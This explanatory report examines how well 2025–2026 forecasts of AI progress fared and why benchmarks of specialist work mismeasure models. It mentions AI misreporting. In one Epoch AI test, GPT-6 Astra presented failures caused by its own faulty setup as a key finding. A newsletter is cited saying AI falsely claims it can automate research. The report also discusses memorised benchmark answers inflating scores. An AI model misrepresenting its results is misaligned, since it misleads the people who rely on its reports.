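Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest ran the forecasting survey mentioned earlier, and Epoch AI later compared the survey's 421 forecasts with the outcomes. Most forecasters found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group wasn't typical of the public or of AI researchers. The starting scores in the table include o3's, which AI Digest added a few weeks after the survey opened.

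| Question | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, expert baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
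| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

A few dozen forecasters explained their answers. On Cybench, some ignored the existing trend and said only that the benchmark looked hard. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. So part of the 20-point miss came from misjudging what companies would report rather than what models could do.

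Forecasters expected companies to train hard for SWE-Bench Verified and scores to climb quickly through the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is puzzled that the best score stopped at 81%. Faulty questions probably don't explain it, since estimates put their share at 5% to 10%.

Forecasters expected scores on Cybench and SWE-Bench Verified to each rise by 1.1 units on the logistic scale introduced earlier. Cybench scores rose by 2.1 units, nearly twice as much as expected, and SWE-Bench Verified scores rose by 0.5 units, about half as much as expected.

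The FrontierMath forecast also involved some luck, since the starting figure of 24% was too high for the standard setup and Epoch AI raised the token budget in November.

### Todd and the expert panel

Benjamin Todd joined the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025. GPT-5 came out that month and scored about 25% on FrontierMath. Todd predicted 32% by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel predicted, and 97% in 2030. The best score passed 32% by the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. Epoch AI's correction of faulty problems accounts for some of the later rise, but the best score had passed Todd's 2026 forecast before the correction.

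Months before Todd joined the panel, the AI Digest forecasters had predicted 40% for an earlier date. They may have started from OpenAI's higher figure for o3. Someone who had read the public results in 2025 could have reached either number.

Todd was further off on open problems. He gave AI a 7% chance of a major mathematical result of this kind by December 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Many mathematicians would have found that reasonable.

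The panel as a whole underestimated progress even more on a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey from November and December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. But a reader's comment on the post points out that the test had only 15 problems. The leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2's five correct answers added two problems to the total that AI could solve.

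According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most over the past 18 months, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that what leaders promised in six months took between six and 18 months. Calling the leaders slightly too optimistic is generous, because 18 months is three times as long as they promised.

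The gap between experts and superforecasters may also have closed. In the panel's survey of April and May 2026, superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030. In the 2022 tournament, the two groups were about equally accurate across all short-run questions, although they differed on AI.

### Cotra's two reviews

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. The longest time horizon then was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours by December. She predicted 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

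In February METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that her forecast already felt much too conservative, and raised her guess for the end of the year to over 100 hours. She also had other evidence, including agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler. But METR's estimate was very noisy, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

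Cotra's March revision may turn out to be too large. In its November update, METR reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra could do tasks about a working week long. If that means 40 hours, it is the top of Cotra's January range and less than half her March guess. The comparison is rough, because METR had changed its tasks by then and newer models may do better.

Cotra's August review covers the ten milestones described earlier. She had given five of them an 80% chance and the other five a 20% chance, so she expected five successes by the end of the year. At an even pace, there would have been about three by mid-August. There were between two and four, depending on how strictly one counts, which is little evidence that she was too cautious.

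She nevertheless estimates in Planned Obsolescence that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The estimate is a judgment about how close models are to completing the remaining tasks, and she delegated much of the scoring to two AI models. Progress in mathematics was well ahead of her expectations and progress in games somewhat ahead, while logistics and video were roughly on track. She doesn't think this means she should automatically raise her probabilities for larger milestones, such as the full automation of AI research.

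### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

*AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, describes AI reaching superintelligence within about three years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They concluded that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months.

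In the scenario, the best SWE-Bench Verified score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than in the scenario. The estimated speed-up that AI gives to AI research was further behind, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of its starting level. Of these measures, only revenue was ahead of the scenario. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion by the end of 2025, compared with $18 billion in the scenario.

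The 65% is an average by category, which Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power. Counting each prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. By August 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, put the pace at 70% to 90%. By then it had dropped the predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, which removed one of the clearest overestimates, so this range and the 65% don't measure quite the same thing.

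Todd points out that the scenario was its authors' single most likely path, and that their median dates were later. A pace of 65% therefore doesn't mean their median forecasts were too fast by the same amount. Still, many readers took the scenario's dates at face value and expected faster progress than occurred.

Predictions about AI working without people have done worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had resolved five prominent claims by September and counts four as misses. The misses were that AI would make radiologists obsolete, write 90% of code by 2025, and be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that agents would join the workforce that year. The only correct claim was that AI would win a gold medal at the IMO. The site picks the most prominent claims, so its 20% success rate doesn't describe forecasters in general, but it does show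 that overestimates were easy to find among people with ready access to the latest results.

### Benchmarks and the world outside them

Some results fit a pattern in which forecasters underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate everything else. Prieto's results fit it, and so does public attention to AI, which both the AI Digest forecasters and *AI 2027* overestimated.

Revenue grew faster than forecasters expected. The AI Digest forecasters predicted about half of what the companies earned. Their starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that with the correct figure and threefold annual growth, they would still have predicted only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. For 2026, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion by December, but Todd reports $100 billion by July. AI use at work also grew somewhat faster than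 most panelists expected, with AI assisting 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025 rather than the predicted 4%.

Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right. Most of the overestimates were in predictions that depended on AI taking over a whole job or on the public caring about AI. Both can come long after people start paying for AI tools and using them daily.

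People also underestimated models' dangerous skills. The AI Digest forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which OpenAI did. According to Epoch AI, the forecasters doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. This question is closer to expert work than the revenue question is, though its outcome depended on OpenAI's judgment of its own models.

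### Trend lines and hunches about difficulty

In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that extended the current trend. Even the median of all their forecasts, which was much more accurate than a typical individual's, didn't clearly beat it. The rule had an advantage because many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. On AI, though, forecasters erred mostly by doubting that the trend would continue.

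AI's own ability to forecast world events is a good test because people had strong intuitions about it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* records that in 2025 Nate Silver, the election forecaster, thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen thought it would need one or two. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, notes that people who extrapolated from trends had long predicted it would happen in 2026 or 2027.

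Forecasts that extended the earlier trend were close to right. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) now thinks language models are close to the best humans on social and political questions. A year earlier, he had written that they couldn't compete. He works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but a contest on Metaculus also suggests that the gap has narrowed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, which is indistinguishable from zero and down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the professionals still finished ahead of every AI system.

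But forecasters who extend a trend still have to choose which one. When the expert panel forecast time horizons in April 2026, the longest horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median year-end forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 hours from superforecasters. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

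METR's original trend, a doubling every seven months, goes from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of December. This almost exactly matches the panel's answer, though the panel may or may not have done the calculation. METR had already published a faster estimate, a doubling every 131 days since 2023, which gives 5.8 hours. Todd predicted six hours. He blames his earlier misses on choosing forecasts between the old and new trends, and on reading scores on a linear scale, which made a rise from 2% to 4% look trivial.

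Assuming the wrong rate of progress leads to larger errors in longer-range forecasts, which is one reason to trust the good one-year results more than the long-range ones. Prieto found that forecasts about two years ahead were not clearly less accurate than those less than a year ahead, but most of these forecasts resolved before progress sped up.

### Why underestimates show up first

Scoring forecasts before their deadlines exaggerates the share that are underestimates. A prediction that AI will solve a famous problem in 2054 fails as soon as AI solves one, but a prediction that AI will do something by 2030 can't fail until 2030, however unlikely it looks. Todd scored forecasts for the end of 2026 in October, when those that AI had already exceeded were known to be too low, but those that might prove too high were still open.

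This doesn't affect the AI Digest survey, because its questions were fixed in advance and Epoch AI scored it after the deadline. That is probably why the survey gives the most balanced picture, though its forecasters were unusually interested in AI.

The misses also aren't separate pieces of evidence. For example, better language models helped to produce all four AI outcomes from the 2022 tournament. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If they were strongly linked, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the smallest of the individual probabilities. That is still a bad forecast, but the four misses should be counted as a single error about language models.

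More generally, suppose *n* forecast errors have the same spread and every pair has a correlation of ρ. Their average is then only as informative as this number of independent errors:

*n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)*

Twenty forecast errors with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.9 independent errors, and adding more questions would never raise that number above two. The 0.5 is an assumed figure, but the correlation must be substantial, because a handful of companies set nearly all the records and one new training method, reasoning, raised scores in mathematics and programming at the same time. Todd's two clear misses, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, are both in those fields.

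The overestimates also overlap. The AI Digest forecasters, *AI 2027*, and Pimpale and colleagues all forecast higher scores on SWE-Bench Verified in 2025 than models achieved, but these are not three independent failures because they concern the same benchmark in the same year. The forecasters overlap as well. Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey, the AI Futures Project helped write the review of that survey, and Todd's comparison of experts with superforecasters draws on a panel he belongs to.

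### How far to correct

Suppose a panel's past forecasts were half the true value. Doubling its next forecast makes sense only if the panel still forecasts the same way. If its members have noticed the misses and switched to the faster trend, doubling corrects the same error twice, and the result will be about twice the true value.

Forecasters do notice their errors. Todd says he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel also raised its expectations of AI's impact by 2040, but by only 0.2 points on a ten-point scale among experts and 0.4 among superforecasters. A large correction may therefore still suit the panel's median forecast but be quite wrong for Todd's.

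Forecasters can also reverse their corrections within months. During 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo moved to later expected dates for the automation of coding. In the first months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project.

A better correction addresses the cause of an error. A forecaster who used the old doubling time should update it, and one who dismissed a benchmark as hard should look at its trend. Neither change helps with forecasting revenue, where even Todd's median of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 may now be too high.

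## Measuring specialist work that has no quick check

Most of those forecasts were easy to score because they were about tests that a program can mark. No program can reliably mark a research plan, a philosophical argument or a chart meant for publication. A specialist has to mark them, which is slow and expensive, and specialists make mistakes too. Errors in building the test can also make scores on this kind of work too low or too high.

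### Scarce writers and wrong answer keys

Nearly 1,000 experts contributed the 2,500 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, describe working with 14 specialized data suppliers to make 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and trading. With 206 tasks, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

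Scarcity also affects the questions themselves. Writers want a task they can state completely, with an answer they can defend, so they leave out the messy details of a real project. This makes a model look better at the job than it is. The newsletter Understanding AI makes the same criticism of most benchmarks, including METR's. By contrast, the first scores are lower when organizers keep only the questions that current models fail, as explained earlier.

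Wrong answer keys lower scores, and on hard questions they are difficult to catch because few people can check the answer. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to verify the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked 321 of the chemistry and biology questions with one of its agents and some independent experts. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers to these questions and supported about 50%, and that the other 20% depended on interpretation.

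FutureHouse's figure may be somewhat high, because published papers can be wrong too. The exam's organizers have estimated expert disagreement on a health-focused subset at 18% or 25%, depending on how they count. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that it had vetted.

Ríos traces the errors to the rule that a question was accepted only if leading models failed it. Such a rule can increase the proportion of faulty questions. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and models can correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The organizers discard the 760 that models get right, which leaves 190 sound questions. All 50 faulty ones stay in, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong. Filtering alone has raised the share of wrong keys from 5% to 21%.

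The effect on a score is simple if a model never happens to match a wrong key. Let *e* be the share of wrong keys and *p* the share of the sound questions that the model answers correctly:

*score = (1 − e) × p*

A perfect model has *p* = 1, so it scores 70% if 30% of the keys are wrong. If it also disagrees with the keys on the disputed 20%, it scores 50%. The 30% of keys that are wrong also reduce measured progress by 30%. A model family that improves from 20% to 80% on the sound questions would appear to improve from 14% to 56%.

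SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of real software bugs, has a similar problem with its hidden tests, which a model's code change must pass. Epoch AI once estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's 500 tasks were faulty. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a closer look at 138 tasks that o3 hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the 138 had serious faults. In one, the tests import a function whose name isn't in the task description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

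That comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 are all sound. A perfect model with no inside knowledge would therefore score about 84%. This makes faulty tasks a much more plausible explanation for the best score stopping at 81% in 2025 than the older estimate did. The AI Digest forecast of 88% was one of the clearer overestimates in the record, but the audit makes it weak evidence that people expected too much of the models.

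The table lists the audits that give a number. The last column is based on the assumption that every fault causes a right answer to be marked wrong, which won't always be true.

| Benchmark | Who checked it | Share with faults | Score of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, chemistry and biology | FutureHouse | about 30% | 70% |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI | at least 16% | 84% |
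| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI | about 30% | 70% |
| FrontierMath, first version | Epoch AI | 42% | 58% |
| CLEVER | Sosso and colleagues | about 50% | 50% |

These benchmarks may be worse than average, because people tend to audit a benchmark once its scores look odd. Epoch AI has started a wider auditing program. In late October 2026 it reported four new verdicts, one "Verified" and three "Flawed". It lacked the information to judge another four benchmarks.

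### Answers in the training data

A model can score higher than faulty tasks would otherwise allow if its training data included the answers. The presence of test questions or their solutions in training data is called contamination. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to it because its tasks come from public software projects, where anyone can read the original fix.

To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the task description, for at least some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only the task's ID.

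OpenAI also has some evidence that models use answers they saw in training, which exposure alone doesn't prove. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter that the task description doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had added a parameter with exactly that name.

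Those 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark. In the six months before OpenAI's announcement, the record rose 6 points, from 74.9% to 80.9%. We can't conclude that memory explains the whole rise, because earlier models may have solved many of the same 31 tasks and OpenAI doesn't give their counts. But a few leaked answers are enough to matter when the remaining gains are this small.

Contamination raises a score at any date. It exaggerates progress only if later models have seen more of the test than earlier ones, which is likely, since people go on posting solutions after a benchmark comes out and newer models train on newer data. Suppose a model has memorized a share *m* of the tasks and can solve a share *p* of the rest:

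*score = m + (1 − m) × p*

If *m* goes from 5% to 25% while *p* goes from 60% to 65%, the score rises from 62% to about 74%. The measured improvement is about 12 points, but the real improvement is 5 points.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of contamination. OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro and estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Anyone who followed the advice may have replaced a test that overstates new models' ability with one that understates it, and a graph that joins the two would be hard to interpret.

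Private questions and questions written after a model's training avoid most of this, but both approaches require the same scarce experts to keep writing new questions.

### When specialists do the marking

The best measurement of how much an automatic test misses comes from METR (2026). METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into an open-source project, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 code changes written by five models, from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A maintainer either accepted each change or asked for revisions, without being told whether a person or a model had written it.

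METR also mixed in 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, but rated about 85% as at least four-fifths of the way to acceptable. Reviewers just differ on the last details, as Ospanov and colleagues' two experts did over Olympiad solutions.

Disagreement of this kind doesn't always lower a score. Let *q* be the share of a model's work that really is good enough, *r* the chance that a grader rejects good work and *a* the chance that a grader accepts bad work:

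*score = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a*

If graders reject 30% of good work and accept 10% of bad work, a model whose work is good 90% of the time scores 64%, and one whose work is good 5% of the time scores 13%. Grading errors like these make progress look slower because they lower the scores of strong models and raise those of weak ones.

METR corrects for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%. This is a sensible correction for *r*, but it doesn't account for *a*. If the maintainers also accept some bad changes, the corrected rates are slightly too high.

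Human baselines are also distorted, which affects what a model's raw score is compared with but not the score itself. On METR's own tasks, timing people who are new to each project lengthens the models' horizons. The times for the longest tasks are often guesses, as Cotra notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and can be too high or too low. The maintainers' review was biased against the models because each model had one attempt, while the 47 human fixes were final versions from the normal process of comments and revision.

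### Half of the passing code would not go in

Even after METR's correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. The acceptance rate averaged about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score across the five models (standard error 2.7). Without the correction, the gap was 35 points.

Some of the rejected changes had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the bug at all. These failures are more serious because wrong answers had passed the tests. GPT-5 did noticeably worse on code quality than the Claude models.

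There are two reasons to think the true gap is smaller. First, METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. It found one exception in the 27 tasks it checked, and correcting for that rate made little difference. But OpenAI's engineers found overly strict tests in 35.5% of the tasks they audited (about 49 tasks, or a tenth of the whole benchmark), so METR may have counted some acceptable changes as failures. Second, METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the quality problems, so part of the gap comes from elicitation.

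The effect is much larger on the time horizon than on the score. When METR fitted its usual curve to these results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the automatic tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

A gap in success rates produces a larger gap in horizons because success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. With the slope that METR's data implied for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's own tasks, a drop from 73% to 47% at a given task length divides the horizon by six. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of six equals a little over nine months of progress.

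The two horizons are rough estimates, since most SWE-bench tasks are short and METR had only broad ranges for their length. More importantly for projections, a constant factor of six would not change the growth rate, just as a constant error in the human times would not. METR tested whether the factor is constant, but the results were inconclusive. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, but the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only models that had held the record. In one of the three projects, the trend went the other way. The 95% interval for the difference in doubling times runs from −158 months to 2 months, which is so wide that it rules out almost nothing.

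These results are for models from 2024 and 2025, so the study is itself an early evaluation. Maintainers might not still reject half of what a late-2026 model writes.

### Failures on work that needs judgment

METR and Epoch AI are the main sources for tests of current models on judgment tasks, where nobody can check the quality of the work quickly or automatically. METR's June progress report (2026) found agents significantly weaker on challenges that call for strategic judgment. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues added judgment tasks related to AI research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays the results reported by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical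 arguments and did worse than people.

A zero like this has the same weakness as GPT-4's near-zero score on the longer seL4 proofs. "Useful to METR" is a high bar, and a model could get much better at designing evaluations without reaching it. The number of designs also matters, since zero successes in ten attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. Many designs by METR's own staff presumably aren't useful either, so the most informative comparison would be with human designs that the same researchers scored without knowing who wrote them. The philosophy result doesn't have the floor problem, because a model's scores can be closer to or further from the human standard.

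METR has become careful on this point when it describes new models. In November, METR (2026) called Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks". It based this judgment mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. It was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

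For *Can AI automate Epoch?*, Epoch AI's researchers tested six models on 11 tasks from their organization's own work. The tasks covered graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee. It had one attempt per task and no human help. Graders applied a rubric with the standards that Epoch AI sets for its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric items on average. For every task, Epoch AI would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision.

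When GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models, it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The section on test setups describes the same mistake. The code presumably ran without errors, but a person with some experience would have looked at the empty answers and suspected the setup.

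The models were better at coding and data analysis than at designing experiments, interpreting results or picking up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even though it had many samples of Epoch AI's charts.

A model can average 65% without finishing any task because it must meet every rubric item to finish one. A count of finished 20-step tasks hides progress on the steps for the same reason. If a task has ten rubric items and a model meets each with the same independent probability, it finishes about 1% of tasks at 65% per item and 11% at 80%, and it needs 93% to finish half. The items aren't independent or equally hard, and Hong and colleagues suspect that the models meet the easier ones. If so, the last third will take longer than this calculation suggests.

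When choosing the tasks, Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 now usually does it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI has partly automated that step. Removing it makes sense for finding out what models still can't do. But a test that drops each task once a model can do it will always show models failing, so the number of removed tasks should be reported next to the score.

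These failures have not lasted very long yet. In February 2026, Epoch AI's Anson Ho tried to get AI to do several of his own tasks, and it failed them all. The test of 11 tasks came out in October. On 17 November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, still didn't meet the standard for employees. That is nine months of failure by a strict pass-or-fail rule, though AI did succeed at one task during that time. The formatting failures in *LatentMD* are more convincing evidence of persistence, because the failure rate hardly changed.

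*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) reaches the same early conclusion about AI research using another new test, InnovationEval. The version in Epoch AI's newsletter adds that AI "will claim otherwise", which sounds much like the false claims of success that Petrov and colleagues noticed in 2025.

### Whether judgment lags or is only harder to see

The usual explanation for this pattern is that reinforcement learning requires a very large number of judgments of a model's attempts. A program that can judge them can get through 100,000 at little expense. If a specialist needs 20 minutes to judge each research plan, the same number takes about 33,000 hours, or some 18 years of full-time work. Whether a research direction was a good choice may not be known for months or years. Developers can train a second model to imitate the specialist's judgments, but then they also reward attempts that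 the second model wrongly rates highly.

This explanation fits Epoch AI's finding that the acceleration was mainly in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI also found a similar divide within a single model in its workplace test. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long pressed for more realistic evaluations, told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

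One counterargument is that judgment may also be improving, but the tests are too imprecise to detect it. Tests of judgment tend to have few tasks, inconsistent graders and a pass mark that hides partial progress. Most are also new, so nobody has scores from older models on the same tasks. Without those scores, a failure in November 2026 is evidence of poor performance at that date, but it can't be used to estimate how fast models are improving.

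METR's maintainer study provides some evidence for this reply. From Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality, which the automatic tests don't measure. We wouldn't expect that if training improved only what a program can check, although developers could have rewarded good style in other ways.

In a more recent case, from political science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) uses SnyderBench to compare AI research proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to come up with better questions. A program can hardly mark study design, so the better designs look like real progress in judgment. Few political scientists could pick better questions than those in the published work of someone at the top of the field, so the failure on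 questions is less damning than it sounds. Hall and Myers also mention an analysis in which AI's "experimental research taste" has doubled every three months since December 2025 and now exceeds an expert baseline. A doubling of taste is hard to interpret, for the reasons Lizka gave about units.

Both explanations are probably partly right, but they lead to different predictions. If training is the obstacle, models' judgment will keep falling further behind until developers find an easy way to grade it. If measurement is the obstacle, models may already have made much of the progress they need despite scoring zero, and their scores will rise without much warning.

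### A repeated test that could tell

Separating the two would require a fixed, private set of judgment tasks and a set of checkable tasks that take people about as long. Models from several generations, including old ones that are still available, would do both sets. Developers have retired many closed models, so it would be best to save outputs now for later comparison.

Graders should compare two pieces of work side by side, without knowing who or what produced them, and pick the better one instead of judging whether each is good enough. This can reveal improvement even when all the work would fail, because one bad research plan can still be better than another. Some pairs should include work by people at known levels, such as a new doctoral student and a senior researcher. Some pairs should be repeated in every round, so that a change in the graders' standards would show up as different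 verdicts on the same work.

If the training explanation is right, newer models will beat older ones by a wide margin on the checkable tasks but only narrowly on the judgment tasks, where they will also pass the human reference points much later. If the measurement explanation is right, newer models will steadily beat older ones on both kinds of task, even while the share of work that anyone would accept without revision stays near zero. The human reference points matter because a win over an older model doesn't mean the same thing on both kinds of task.

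Comparing models on this kind of work takes a lot of specialist time because it requires many comparisons. If a newer model's work really is better 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons are needed for an 80% chance of detecting this. At half an hour each, that is 100 hours of specialist time for one pair of models in one field. With only 11 tasks and one comparison on each, a model would have to win at least 10 to make chance an unlikely explanation.

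Epoch AI has listed over sixty tasks in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings are opinions and could shift as researchers become more or less optimistic. But testers could start by drawing tasks at random from the list, which would at least stop them from picking tasks that suit their expectations.

An easier version would use old research proposals whose outcomes are already known. Many research groups have these, including unpublished ones that failed. A model could read two proposals and predict which one worked. A program could mark the answer, but the task would still require a sense of which ideas are promising. Developers could also train on such pairs if they had enough of them. If scores jumped after that training, and human graders comparing research plans found a matching improvement, that would be good evidence that the shortage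 of verdicts had been the problem.
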